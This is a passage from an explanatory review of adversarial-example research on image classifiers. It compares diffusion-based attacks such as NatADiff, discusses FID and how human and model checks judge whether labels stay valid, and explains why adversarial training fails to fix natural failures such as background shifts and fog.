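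In tests with random wrong classes, removing the altered copies lowered the average success rate from 56.8% to 48.7%, and setting μ to 0 instead lowered it to 52.1%. The full method takes about 103 seconds per picture, compared with 13.5 for AdvDiff's guidance, so 2,000 pictures take about 57 hours on one graphics card.

### What the success rates measure

Collins and colleagues made pictures using ResNet-50's gradients and tested them on nine classifiers, including ResNet-50 itself. They compared NatADiff with AutoAttack and with two methods, DiffAttack and ACA, that use a diffusion model to alter an existing photograph. The second column of numbers below leaves out ResNet-50 because every attack had full access to it.

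| Pictures | Average error, nine classifiers | Average error without ResNet-50 | Error of an adversarially trained ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean photographs | 5.7% | 5.7% | 3.0% |
| AutoAttack | 18.4% | 8.2% | 3.9% |
| DiffAttack | 47.2% | 41.6% | 35.3% |
| ACA | 52.9% | 49.6% | 49.8% |
| AdvDiff guidance, random wrong class | 39.0% | 31.4% | 31.4% |
| NatADiff, random wrong class | 56.8% | 51.8% | 55.3% |
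| NatADiff, similar wrong class | 68.2% | 64.3% | 65.3% |

AutoAttack's noise hardly affects the other classifiers, while untargeted NatADiff pictures fool them most of the time. The adversarially trained ResNet does no better than the others. But the clean photographs are a poor baseline. ResNet-50 gets only 5.3% of them wrong, compared with about 24% on ImageNet, so they are easier than usual. They are also real photographs, whereas a classifier may fail on a generated picture just because the generator drew it badly or drew the wrong thing for the class name.

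The paper doesn't report how often classifiers misclassify pictures generated without any steering, but other results suggest the rate might be about 30%. AdvDiff pictures aimed at a random class fooled classifiers other than the one supplying the gradients 31% to 34% of the time, whether the gradients came from ResNet-50, Inception-v3 or a large vision transformer. In a small test with 50 pictures and very weak classifier guidance, NatADiff fooled the other classifiers 33% of the time. If about 30% of Stable Diffusion's pictures would have been misclassified anyway, nearly half of untargeted NatADiff's 64.3% fooling rate has little to do with its method.

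A newer generator may have a much lower failure rate. In *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone*, Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale (2026) used a later version of Stable Diffusion to generate plain pictures of ImageNet classes. Classifiers were at most about one percentage point less accurate on these than on real photographs. The baseline therefore has to come from the same generator as the attack.

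The two adversarially trained classifiers in the NatADiff study also date from 2018 or before. Much stronger ones exist now, but they may not do much better. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey of diffusion attacks, describes a method that changes the estimated clean picture at each step and fools leading RobustBench classifiers almost 100% of the time.

### Do the pictures resemble natural failures?

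NatADiff's other claim is that its pictures resemble real photographs that fool classifiers. To test this, Collins and colleagues used the Fréchet inception distance, or FID, which compares two sets of pictures. A program runs both sets through an Inception network and records the network's internal features for every picture. It then computes the average m of each set's features and their covariance C, which describes how they vary together. The distance is

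FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + trace(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

With only one feature, the FID is the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the averages are 3 and 1 and the standard deviations are 2 and 1, the FID is 4 + 1 = 5. A lower FID means the sets are more alike.

Targeted NatADiff pictures are closer to ImageNet-A (FID 77.3) than pictures made with AdvDiff's guidance (92.4). But untargeted NatADiff, which has the highest success rate, scores 95.9, slightly worse than clean photographs at 94.7. DiffAttack (76.8) and ACA (77.9), which alter existing photographs, come about as close to ImageNet-A as targeted NatADiff does. Collins and colleagues attribute the good scores of these two methods to the low FID of the clean photographs they start from, but the 94.7 in their own table isn't low.

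The number of pictures also affects FID. Targeted NatADiff scores 77.3 with 2,000 pictures and 212.0 with 150 made the same way. The usual version of the clean set has 1,000 photographs, half as many as the NatADiff sets, and this smaller number probably raises its FID. With equal numbers, the clean photographs might score closer to ImageNet-A than the untargeted pictures do.

FID also can't identify why a classifier fails. Two sets of images can have similar features because they share backgrounds, colours or mediocre picture quality. A score of 77.3 is therefore weak evidence that NatADiff reproduces the mistakes in ImageNet-A.

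### Pictures with two correct labels

The prompt "toilet paper and tiger" can produce a tiger next to a roll of toilet paper. If the classifier labels this picture "toilet paper", it is a doubtful hard positive, like the goldfish with a teapot behind its bowl. When Collins and colleagues raised μ from 0.2 to 0.5, the average success rate rose from 56.8% to 69.5%, but some of the additional successes were pictures like this or pictures in which the wrong class had completely replaced the true one.

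They chose μ = 0.2 because they saw neither problem at that setting. But the published procedure can raise μ and s and start again whenever a picture fails to fool the classifier, so the pictures that took the most attempts may have had a higher μ. People checked a sample from easily recognized classes and reported the true class in 91% of cases, but the only answers listed are "true class", "wrong class" and "neither", so a viewer who saw both a tiger and toilet paper could not report both.

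### Steering with the classifier's answers

NatADiff relies on mistakes transferring from one classifier to another. In *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) argue that making pictures more transferable tends to bring in visible features of the wrong class. They instead query the target classifier directly, using only the probabilities it gives for each class, without needing its gradients.

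One program starts from a real photograph and works out the noisy version from which a diffusion model would redraw it. During the redrawing, the program tries small random changes at each step and uses the classifier's output probabilities to estimate which changes make a wrong answer more likely. With 720 queries per picture, this lowered the average accuracy of 11 classifiers to 12.1%. The best transfer-based method lowered it to 17.7% without access to the target classifier, so the comparison favours the method that used queries.

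The researchers also tried guiding the drawing towards whichever wrong class was currently most probable. This reduced accuracy by a further 4.1 to 15.3 percentage points, depending on how the program used its queries. However, strong guidance could add features of that class to the picture. Their alternative slightly changes the numbers that represent the original prompt. With 60 queries per step for the main attack, it reduced accuracy by 5.9 to 24.6 points and raised FID by at most 0.7. Each picture is tuned to one classifier, so these results don't show that other classifiers share the weakness.

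### Letting a language model choose the scene

Some newer methods search over descriptions of a scene instead of adjusting the image's numerical values. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) uses a genetic algorithm to write prompts such as "two green dogs wearing clothes stretching on a foggy day". The algorithm repeatedly varies and recombines the most successful candidates. A language model can make the search more flexible by proposing scenes that researchers didn't list.

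Song, Go and Jung gave a small language model that can also read pictures the task of proposing edits to a real photograph. In each round, it suggests a new background, a change of weather and a new colour or material. An image editor makes each change, and the program measures how close the classifier is to a mistake:

J = highest probability of any wrong class − probability of the true class

The classifier is wrong when J is above zero. The program reports the best and worst suggestions to the language model, which then proposes more specific versions of the best one. The program also combines edits, such as fog and a new background, and keeps a combination only if it raises J. When an edit causes a misclassification, the language model compares the original and edited pictures and can reject the result as implausible.

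The search is limited to 100 classifier queries per photograph. It had a higher success rate than four rival query-based methods on all eight classifiers tested, including two adversarially trained ones. The best rival had an 82.6% success rate on ResNet-50. An edit description that works on one photograph often works on others of the same class.

Sivakumar and colleagues draw new pictures instead of editing photographs. Their program begins with a caption such as "a photo of a dragonfly" and follows these steps:

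1. A language model writes ten variations that add another object, change the dragonfly's appearance or change the setting.
2. A second language model removes captions with a perplexity of 80 or more, meaning that their wording is too improbable.
3. An image generator draws one picture for each remaining caption.
4. An object detector discards pictures in which it can't find a dragonfly.
5. A classifier, usually ResNet-50, scores the rest, and the program keeps the picture with the highest loss.

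The program then adds another change to the winning caption and repeats the process, up to three rounds in all. For example, one dragonfly ended up perched on a teacup against a blurred pond, surrounded by tiny planets. Average accuracy across four classifiers was 77.0% after one round, 49.5% after two and 24.0% after three. Adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 did not do significantly better than the ordinary one.

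This method largely avoids the hidden noise that affects AdvDiff. The classifier chooses among at most ten finished pictures in each round, which is far too little control to tune 150,528 colour values. The failures are also easier to explain. In 569 cases where the added object was a hot-air balloon, six classifiers all chose the same picture as the hardest. Three models that played no part in the selection were 11.9 percentage points less accurate on these pictures than on other versions of the same images.

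But "balloon" is itself an ImageNet class, so these pictures may also have two correct labels. The instructions to the language model don't forbid objects from other ImageNet classes, and added objects reduced accuracy more than changes to the dragonfly or its setting did. Song, Go and Jung handle this better by counting an attack as a failure if the edit names another ImageNet class and the classifier predicts that class.

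The detector is another weak point. People checked a sample of pictures, and about one in six of those that passed the detector did not show the intended object. Keeping the picture with the highest loss makes this worse, because a classifier is especially likely to have a high loss on a picture that is labeled "dragonfly" but doesn't contain one.

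## Checking that the label is still correct

When a picture no longer matches its label, a test can count a classifier's correct answer as a mistake. Researchers have used similarity scores, limits on pixel changes, other models' answers and human votes to catch such pictures, but all of these can fail.

### How wrong labels distort a failure rate

Suppose a generator makes 1,000 pictures and a classifier disagrees with the intended label on 300 of them, a failure rate of 30%. People then look at the 300 and find that 100 no longer show the intended class. Those 100 are not failures, and they are not pictures of the class either, so they have to come out of both halves of the fraction:

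(300 − 100) / (1,000 − 100) = 200 / 900 ≈ 22%

This calculation assumes that the label is still correct for all 700 pictures where the classifier's prediction matched it. If the label is wrong for 50 of them, 850 valid pictures remain and the failure rate is 200/850, or 23.5%. Checking only the apparent failures takes less work, but it can only lower the measured failure rate.

Selecting the pictures that a classifier appears to get wrong also raises the share of wrong labels. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 generated pictures no longer show the class on their label, and that a classifier is right on 90% of the other 9,800. It makes 980 real mistakes. If it also disagrees with all 200 wrong labels, these make up 17% of its 1,180 apparent failures, compared with 2% of the original pictures. For a classifier that is right on 99% of the correctly labelled pictures, the share is 67%. The apparent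 failures of a more accurate classifier therefore need more careful checking.

### Small changes that alter the class

Researchers who use a norm bound usually don't check that the label is still correct. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) tested whether skipping this check is safe for handwritten digits. Tramèr and colleagues (2020), including some of the same researchers, extended the work.

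Their program starts with a test digit, such as an 8, and searches the training digits of other classes for the one that best matches it after slight rotation, shifting and resizing, perhaps a 3. It then makes the 8 as similar to that 3 as the bound allows. One version limits how much each pixel may change. Another tries to change as few pixels as possible, by copying only the groups of pixels that seem to turn the 8 into a 3. The program doesn't use the classifiers under test, because it is meant to change what people see.

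Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. The researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the bound. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| Change to the digit | Share that people read as a different digit |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Few pixels, about 26 on average when it worked | 55% |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel, automated | 21% |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel, by hand | 26% |
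| Up to 0.4 per pixel, automated | 37% |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel, by hand | 88% |

The 55% and 21% figures are uncertain. Both papers say that 70% of viewers had to agree on the new digit, but the 2019 paper reports only 48 and 14 digits out of 100 under that rule. The 2020 paper lists 55 digits with a new label, 34 with the old one and 18 without a consensus, which adds up to 107. Replacing the 55 with 48 gives 100. The higher figures may count every digit whose most common label changed, even if fewer than 70% of viewers agreed on it.

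Tramèr and colleagues then tested a certified network. For 87% of the test digits, a proof guarantees that the network will keep giving the correct original label under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 automated pictures at that bound, its answers matched the original labels 96% of the time but people's labels only 63% of the time. On the 50 handmade ones, they matched people's labels 12% of the time. The proof is sound, but it guarantees a constant answer even where the right answer changes. Scoring against outdated labels can therefore count a classifier's mistakes as correct, as well as count its correct answers as mistakes.

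Robust networks did worse on these digits than an undefended one. On the automatically generated pictures with a bound of 0.3 that people had relabelled, the undefended network gave the new label 33% of the time, and a network adversarially trained at 0.3 never did. There were only 21 such pictures, so the two networks differed on just seven. The result also depends on which undefended network is used, since the one in the 2019 paper never gave the new label either. Tramèr and colleagues provided better evidence by training a series of networks at increasing bounds, which agreed with people less often as the bound grew.

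The researchers suggest that tidy datasets make this possible. The number of bright pixels, for example, is generally a poor clue to whether a digit is an 8, but in MNIST it is a fairly good one, and noise of 0.4 doesn't remove it. A network that relies on this clue is very stable but can miss a change from an 8 to a 3. Rotating and shifting the training digits reduced the problem, but networks trained at large bounds still did worse than the undefended one.

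A bound of 0.3 is about 76 steps out of 255, far above the usual bounds for ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues also cite research in which changes of 16 steps made an ImageNet cat look like a shower curtain, and changes of 25 steps reliably misled people on CIFAR-10. These changes are still three or four times the usual bounds, so we can't tell from these results whether standard tests have the same problem.

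### Pictures that people misread in a standard test

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found the problem at the usual CIFAR-10 bound of 8/255. They trained a network that kept 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, then examined the 2,629 attacked test images it misclassified. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a language model that accepts images, labelled each one. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence.

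By this rule, 727 of the pictures were invalid. Removing them leaves 9,273 pictures, of which the network labelled 7,371 correctly, so its failure rate falls from 26.3% to 20.5%. For 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. The attack had made these pictures look like another class, so the network's answer was arguably right. The other invalid pictures showed no clear object.

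The correction is rough. The three raters were all on the research team and looked only at pictures the network got wrong, so their corrections could only raise its score. CIFAR-10 pictures are also tiny, and the raters made mistakes even on the unattacked versions, so some of the 727 may have been hard to read from the start. However, the rule for keeping a picture was lenient, and a stricter one would have removed more.

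Bartoldson and colleagues also estimate that people would label 90.46% of all the attacked pictures correctly. The raters never saw the 7,371 pictures that the network got right, so the estimate assumes that people would label all of those correctly. If the estimate is about right, a classifier could reach 100% robust accuracy on this test only by giving the original label to some pictures that people would label differently.

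The amount of noise is only part of the explanation, because random noise of the same size rarely changes what people see. Bartoldson and colleagues cite experiments with ImageNet photographs in which attacks on robust networks misled people more easily than attacks on ordinary networks. Once training has made a network less sensitive to meaningless patterns, an attack has to use features that people also respond to. It may therefore become less safe to assume that a norm bound keeps the label correct as classifiers become more robust.

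### Similarity scores as a substitute for checking

Attacks without a pixel limit often use a similarity score instead. One is SSIM, the structural similarity index that PASS builds on. Another is LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), which runs the original and altered pictures through a trained network and measures the distance between their internal features. A lower LPIPS value means the pictures are more alike. Researchers may accept any altered picture whose score stays within some threshold.

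Neither score depends on the class, so a threshold on either one has the same weakness as in the painted strawberry example. In a photo of a small bird in a large sky, replacing the bird with a kite can lower the average SSIM less than adding fog that leaves the bird recognizable.

These scores also do poorly at the easier task of predicting whether people will notice that a picture has been edited. The best evidence comes from the SCOOTER study, in which Fazlija and colleagues collected human ratings for six attacks.

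### SCOOTER: whether people notice the edit

All six attacks targeted the same ResNet-50, adversarially trained at 4/255. They started from 2,966 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly. Three attacks alter colours. SemAdv shifts the hue and saturation of the whole picture, cAdv recolours some regions, and NCF recolours each part of the scene with colours taken from real photographs of similar things. The other three (DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA) use diffusion models.

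The researchers recruited participants online and screened them for colour vision, attention and understanding of the task. The 346 people who completed the study each rated 50 real photographs and 50 successful attack pictures, all from the same attack, on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). This produced 17,300 ratings of real photographs and 17,300 of attack pictures.

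An ordinary significance test can't show that two sets of pictures look equally real, because a small study may fail to detect a difference. Fazlija and colleagues therefore used an equivalence test, which starts by assuming that the average ratings differ by more than a chosen margin. An attack passes only if the data contradict this assumption. They set the margin at 0.2 points because, in simulations of millions of groups of 50 participants, the average rating of real photographs varied by up to roughly that much from group to group.

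| Attack | Fooled the network | Average rating, attacked pictures | Average rating, real photographs | Automated quality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 21 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 19 |
| NCF | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 31 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 21 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 17 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 11 |

No attack passed. AdvPP came closest, but the gap between its attacked pictures and real ones was still 1.11 points, more than five times the margin. A seventh attack, tested later and designed to transfer between networks, also failed, with an average rating of −0.52, and it fooled the network only 3.6% of the time.

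NCF fooled the network far more often than any other attack, and people rated its pictures as the most obviously edited. Yet it had the best automated quality score. To calculate this score, the researchers ranked the six attacks on each of eight measures, gave five points for first place and none for last, and added these up.

NCF may have scored high partly because it produced more successful pictures. Several of the measures compare the whole set of attacked pictures with the set of real photographs, and small sets tend to do worse on one such measure, the Fréchet distance. NCF, with about 2,735 successful pictures, had the best result on the study's Fréchet distance, and AdvPP, with only 241, had the worst.

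Comparing the pictures one by one avoids this problem. Fazlija and colleagues tested 15 measures that compare an altered picture with its original, including SSIM and LPIPS. For each attack, they calculated how closely each measure's ranking of the pictures matched the ranking from human ratings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The highest score was 0.459, from the newer measure TOPIQ on pictures from the SemAdv attack. SSIM had the lowest score of the 15 on the same pictures, at 0.071. On the other five attacks, no measure scored above 0.27.

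Most pictures had few ratings, which makes these correlations look weaker than they are. NCF pictures had fewer than two ratings each on average, so a picture's rating depended heavily on who saw it. But AdvPP pictures had about ten ratings each, and the best measure's correlation was still only 0.097.

SCOOTER tested whether people notice edits, but participants never named the object in a picture, so the study didn't check whether the labels were still correct. The instructions told them to count unnatural colours as a modification, so someone who saw a bright red lizard would correctly choose "definitely modified" while still seeing a lizard. A picture with a low rating can therefore still be a hard positive, and a higher rating doesn't guarantee that it is one. ACA had the third-best average rating, but Fazlija and colleagues describe its results as entirely new pictures that only vaguely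 resemble the originals. We can't tell from the ratings how many of the study's nearly 7,000 attacked pictures still belong to their original classes.

### Other models as judges

A cheaper way to check that a picture still shows its class is to run other classifiers on it, but they may make the same mistakes as the classifier being tested. Song and colleagues used a second classifier this way, and about half of their generated images of the digit 1 still failed the human vote.

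The opposite error is to throw away real hard positives. Of the ACA pictures that people rated, 52.9% also fooled all four other networks that Fazlija and colleagues tried. A rule that at least one of those networks must give the original label would reject all of these pictures. Some may no longer show their original class and others may be real hard positives, but we can't tell which from the networks' answers.

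A vision-language model, which processes both pictures and text, can be used to judge images without special training. Fazlija and colleagues gave GPT-4o almost the same rating task as their human participants. It rated 96% of the real photographs positively and 95% of the NCF pictures negatively, but it rated only 61% of the ACA pictures and 29% of the AdvPP pictures negatively. Using GPT-4o to rate a full set of 2,966 pictures would have cost about $5, compared with about $293 for a human study of one attack.

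The results from Bartoldson and colleagues are more relevant to labels. GPT-4 gave the original label to 44.12% of the 2,629 attacked pictures, while the three people averaged about 64%. As the only judge, GPT-4 would have rejected 1,469 pictures, twice as many as the combined vote did. Both models are now old, and a current one may well do better. It would still need to be tested against people on attacked pictures, because a judge that is accurate on ordinary photographs may fail on pictures made to fool classifiers.

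### Asking people what they see

The most direct check is to show people the picture and ask for its class. Taking the majority answer from several viewers reduces the effect of careless mistakes. If each viewer is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right 89.6% of the time and a majority of five 94.2%. More viewers don't help when everyone misreads the picture in the same way, but in that case the correct label has arguably changed.

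Song and colleagues asked workers to vote on the labels of generated digits and let them answer "N/A" if a picture looked wrong or belonged to no class. They first tried the procedure on ordinary handwritten digits, where the majority vote matched the official label 99.6% of the time. In a second experiment, they tried to make adversarially trained networks give particular wrong answers. The attack succeeded, and people still gave the intended label, for 85.2% of handwritten digits, 84.2% of house numbers and 91.1% of faces classified as male or female.

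In a separate test, workers saw a digit generated to fool a certified network next to a real one, and they picked out the generated one about 77% or 78% of the time, depending on the network. Most of these digits were recognizable as fakes but still readable as the intended digit, which shows that a picture can look artificial and keep its label.

Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, report much higher agreement with the intended labels than the 87% to 89% for the digits that fooled certified networks. They used a GAN with separate controls for style, such as viewpoint and furniture, and for small random details, and adjusted one or the other until a classifier failed. Three workers labelled each of 4,800 pictures of cars, cats and ten kinds of scene. The majority label matched the intended one for 98.7% of pictures with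 altered style and 99.7% of those with altered details.

The difference from the digit results doesn't show that this generator preserves labels better in general. For scenes, cars and cats, Poursaeed and colleagues used it to attack ordinary classifiers, which a few small steps could fool, while Song and colleagues attacked certified and adversarially trained networks. Cars and cats are also harder to confuse than a badly drawn 1 and a 7. Finally, Poursaeed and colleagues describe workers choosing from a list of possible labels but don't mention an "N/A" option. Without one, a worker who sees a distorted room may choose "bedroom" because nothing else fits better.

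They also report no label vote for one of their experiments, in which they altered faces until a classifier changed its answer from male to female or the reverse. They note that some of the edits removed a man's beard or made a woman's face more masculine, so people might have changed their answers too. The 98.7% and 99.7% figures apply only to the scenes, cars and cats.

*When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) examines the same problem in software testing, where programs generate the test cases. An image that belongs to no class should be removed from the test, but one that clearly shows a different class can be kept with a new label. Asking only whether the old label still fits doesn't distinguish between these cases.

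### Wrong labels on real photographs

An attack can't have changed the class of an unedited photograph, but the label can be wrong from the start. Each ImageNet photograph also has only one official label, even if it shows several objects, so a classifier can correctly name one of them and still be marked wrong. To avoid this in SCOOTER, Fazlija and colleagues used a revised set of ImageNet labels and kept only photographs that showed exactly one ImageNet object.

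ImageNet-A's creators estimate that about 90% of its labels are correct. The wrong labels make little difference to a weak classifier's score. DeiT-base scored 28.2%, and if all the wrong labels counted against it, its accuracy on the correctly labelled photographs would be 28.2/90, or about 31%. By the same calculation, a classifier that scored 88% would be nearly 98% accurate on those photographs, and label errors would account for five-sixths of its apparent 12% failure rate.

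## Why robust training leaves natural failures in place

Wrong labels explain some of the apparent failures on ordinary photographs, but not why robust training fixes so few of them. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. The ordinary network misclassified 11,927 of them. The robust network labelled 2,140 of these (18%) correctly, but misclassified 5,002 others that the ordinary network had labelled correctly.

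That robust network was trained with a fairly small l2 bound of 1. A network trained with a bound of 3 fixed 1,807 of the ordinary network's mistakes but made 8,463 new ones.

Researchers have proposed four explanations, which could all be true. Natural changes may lie far outside the norm bound used in robust training. Robust training may make a network rely more on backgrounds, or cope worse with broad changes such as fog. Robust training may also remove only the features that faint noise can disturb and leave other misleading features in place.

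### How far a small movement takes a picture

Suppose a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels is black on the left and white on the right, and the edge between the two halves moves sideways by one pixel. One pixel changes in each of the 224 rows, and each of its three colour values goes from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. In total, 672 values change by 1:

l2 distance = √672 ≈ 25.9

l-infinity distance = 1

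Moayeri and colleagues tested robust networks trained with bounds of at most 5 in l2 or 8/255 in l-infinity. The one-pixel shift is about five times the l2 bound and 32 times the l-infinity bound. Shifting a much softer edge, with a brightness difference of only 0.2, still exceeds both bounds, changing the image by 5.2 in l2 and 51/255 in l-infinity. Real photographs contain many edges, and a new pose or background changes far more than one column of pixels.

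Adversarial training therefore doesn't guarantee that the network will classify the shifted picture correctly, though it still may. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) reports that training within a tiny l2 ball made networks robust well beyond that ball. Distance explains why robust training may not help with natural changes, but not why a robust network would do worse on them than an ordinary one.

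### Why a background can protect against noise

Moayeri and colleagues derive a possible reason from a simple model that predicts a number y from a list of features x by taking a weighted sum, w·x. Some features are core, meaning they determine y, and the others are spurious.

An attacker may add a change δ to the features, with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε. This moves the prediction by w·δ, which can be at most ε‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. For an l2 attack, ‖w‖_q is the l2 norm of the weights. For an l-infinity attack, it is the sum of their absolute values. The attacker picks the direction that increases the existing error r, so the worst squared error is

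(|r| + ε‖w‖_q)²

If the features and the noise in y follow a normal distribution, r has a mean of zero and some variance σ², and |r| averages c₁σ, where c₁ = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80. Multiplying out the square and averaging gives

L = σ² + 2c₁σ · ε‖w‖_q + ε²‖w‖_q²

which Moayeri and colleagues write as

L = (1 − c₁²)σ² + (c₁σ + ε‖w‖_q)²

Ordinary training minimizes only σ². Adversarial training also penalizes large weights, and the norm of the attack determines how it measures their size.

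Take one core feature and one spurious feature, each with a variance of 1, and a correlation of 0.9 between them. The true value of y is the core feature plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the attacker's budget is ε = 0.5. If the weights are w_c and w_s, the ordinary squared error is

σ² = (w_c − 1)² + w_s² + 2 · 0.9 · (w_c − 1) · w_s + 0.01

| Core weight, spurious weight | Ordinary error | Loss under l2 attack | Loss under l-infinity attack | Ordinary error without the correlation |
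|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0.010 | 0.340 | 0.340 | 0.010 |
| 0.93, 0 | 0.015 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.015 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.060 | 0.323 | 0.505 | 0.510 |
| 0.7, 0.25 | 0.028 | 0.264 | 0.379 | 0.163 |

Under an l2 attack, splitting the weight equally between the core and spurious features lowers the loss from 0.340 to 0.323, although it makes the ordinary error six times as large. The loss falls because two weights of 0.5 have an l2 norm of only 0.71, compared with 1 for a single weight of 1, so the attacker can move the prediction less. Shrinking the core weight to 0.93 and ignoring the spurious feature works about as well. But the best defence against this attack does use the spurious feature, since an uneven split, with 0.7 on the core feature and 0.25 on the spurious one, lowers the loss to 0.264, which is close to the lowest possible.

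This defence reduces ordinary accuracy when the correlation disappears, such as when somebody photographs a land bird by a lake. The ordinary error of the equal split then rises from 0.06 to 0.51, while a model that uses only the core feature still has an error of 0.01.

An l-infinity attack doesn't produce the same effect here, because changing both features by 0.5 uses no more of the attack budget than changing one. Two weights of 0.5 also have the same sum as a single weight of 1, so moving weight to the spurious feature gives no protection and increases the ordinary error.

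The result changes if the spurious feature has larger values. If they are three times as large, a weight of 0.167 affects the prediction as much as 0.5 did before. The weights 0.5 and 0.167 add up to only 0.667, and the loss under an l-infinity attack falls to 0.301, below that of any model that uses only the core feature. Backgrounds might work like this in photographs, since a change of 4/255 in every colour value can't turn a forest into a lake.

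This is a model of linear regression, not of a deep image classifier. Moayeri and colleagues also point out that it treats core and spurious features as separate parts of the input. In a photograph they can overlap, for example when the object's colour is itself the spurious feature.

### Tests on twenty robust networks

Moayeri and colleagues tested whether real networks behave this way by comparing 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks with ordinary versions. The 20 were ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 networks, with five l2 bounds and five l-infinity bounds for each design.

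Moayeri and colleagues first measured how much of its ImageNet accuracy each network kept on ObjectNet and ImageNet-C. On ImageNet-C, where noise or blur damages the object and the background alike, robust and ordinary networks kept roughly the same share. On ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual rooms and from unusual angles, robust networks kept a smaller share than ordinary ones. They conclude that robust training hurts only when a spurious correlation breaks.

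The lower ObjectNet scores could come from the unusual angles rather than the backgrounds. Comparing the share of ImageNet accuracy that each classifier keeps may also be unfair to robust networks, which are less accurate on ImageNet. If every classifier lost 40 percentage points on ObjectNet, one with 76% on ImageNet would keep 47% of its accuracy, while one with 56% would keep only 29%, even if neither had trained on adversarial noise.

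The ImageNet-9 dataset gives more direct evidence because it changes only the background. It contains objects cut out of photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds. In one version, the background comes from another picture of the same class, and in the other, it comes from a picture of a random class. A network's background gap is the difference in its accuracy between the two versions.

Nine of the ten l2 networks and five of the ten l-infinity networks had a larger gap than the ordinary network of the same design. A ResNet-50 with the largest l2 bound, 5, lost 18.9% of its accuracy when the backgrounds became random, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50. This is an extreme case, since the robust network was also much less accurate on ordinary ImageNet pictures (56.1% against 75.8%).

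On Waterbirds, all ten l2 networks and six of the ten l-infinity networks lost more accuracy than ordinary networks when birds appeared against the wrong background. The researchers kept the networks' features fixed and trained only a new final layer to tell land birds from water birds. The difference therefore depends on what the final layer can easily learn from the robust features, and a fully retrained network might behave differently.

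In another test, they added noise to either the object or its surroundings and measured how much each reduced accuracy. The l2 networks became less sensitive to the object relative to the background as their bound grew. The l-infinity networks showed the same trend on a set with ten broad classes but not on ImageNet's full 1,000 classes. The researchers suggest that backgrounds differ less between 1,000 narrow classes, which makes the backgrounds easier for an attacker to alter and less useful as protection.

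Researchers also tested whether a spurious feature can protect a network. They tinted CIFAR-10 pictures red or green, so that the colour usually indicated which half of the classes a picture belonged to, and trained ordinary networks on them. The stronger the correlation, the better the networks did under attack, as long as the test pictures were tinted the same way. The gain in accuracy under attack was up to four times the gain on clean pictures. The tint raised one colour channel by 0.25, about eight times the usual CIFAR-10 limit on adversarial noise (8/255), so an attack within that limit could remove only a little of the tint.

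### When training on noise makes a network rely less on spurious features

The evidence that adversarial training increases reliance on spurious features is weaker for l-infinity training than for l2 training, and some results suggest the opposite. When Moayeri and colleagues repeated their tests with a wider ResNet-50, some l-infinity networks had smaller background gaps than the network trained without adversarial examples. Lower accuracy may account for part of this, since a less accurate network has less accuracy to lose. But the researchers say their theory can't explain why l-infinity training would reduce reliance on a spurious feature.

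Wang and colleagues found conditions under which this can happen. They studied a linear classifier with two features, a core feature that always matches the class and a spurious one that matches it with probability ζ. They also varied how easy each feature is to separate, meaning the distance between its values for the two classes relative to their spread. To keep the mathematics manageable, they trained one classifier on clean data, used it to compute adversarial noise, and trained a second classifier on the noisy data. They then tested both on data in which the spurious feature matched the class only half the time.

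With a moderate correlation, training on l-infinity noise often made the classifier more accurate on the balanced test data. With a very strong correlation, it helped only if the core feature was easier to separate than the spurious one. If the spurious feature was easier, training on either l2 or l-infinity noise made the classifier worse. Training on l2 noise gave no consistent benefit in any of these conditions.

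Experiments with full adversarial training showed the same pattern. But every experiment used linear classifiers and artificial data with two numbers per example, and the theoretical results used a tiny noise budget of 0.01. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that separability is hard to measure in real pictures, so we can't yet use their result to predict which photograph collections would benefit. The result does show that adversarial training doesn't always increase reliance on spurious features, and that the l2 results may not hold for l-infinity.

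### Why resistance to noise can make fog harder

Robust training can also cause failures when the background stays the same. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) attribute these failures to the kinds of detail a network uses. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves are broad, gradual changes in brightness, and high-frequency waves are fine detail, such as grain or fur. Random noise contains relatively more fine detail than a natural picture, while fog and reduced contrast mostly affect the broad patterns.

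A network that learns to ignore fine detail resists noise better, but it then depends more on the broad patterns that fog disturbs. The researchers compared three CIFAR-10 networks of the same design. Each row except the one for clean images is an average over five levels of image corruption.

| Pictures | Ordinary training | Training with random noise | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.26% | 93.69% | 87.25% |
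| Shot noise | 67.73% | 92.33% | 82.75% |
| Glass blur | 56.77% | 80.46% | 80.17% |
| Fog | 89.97% | 71.94% | 72.63% |
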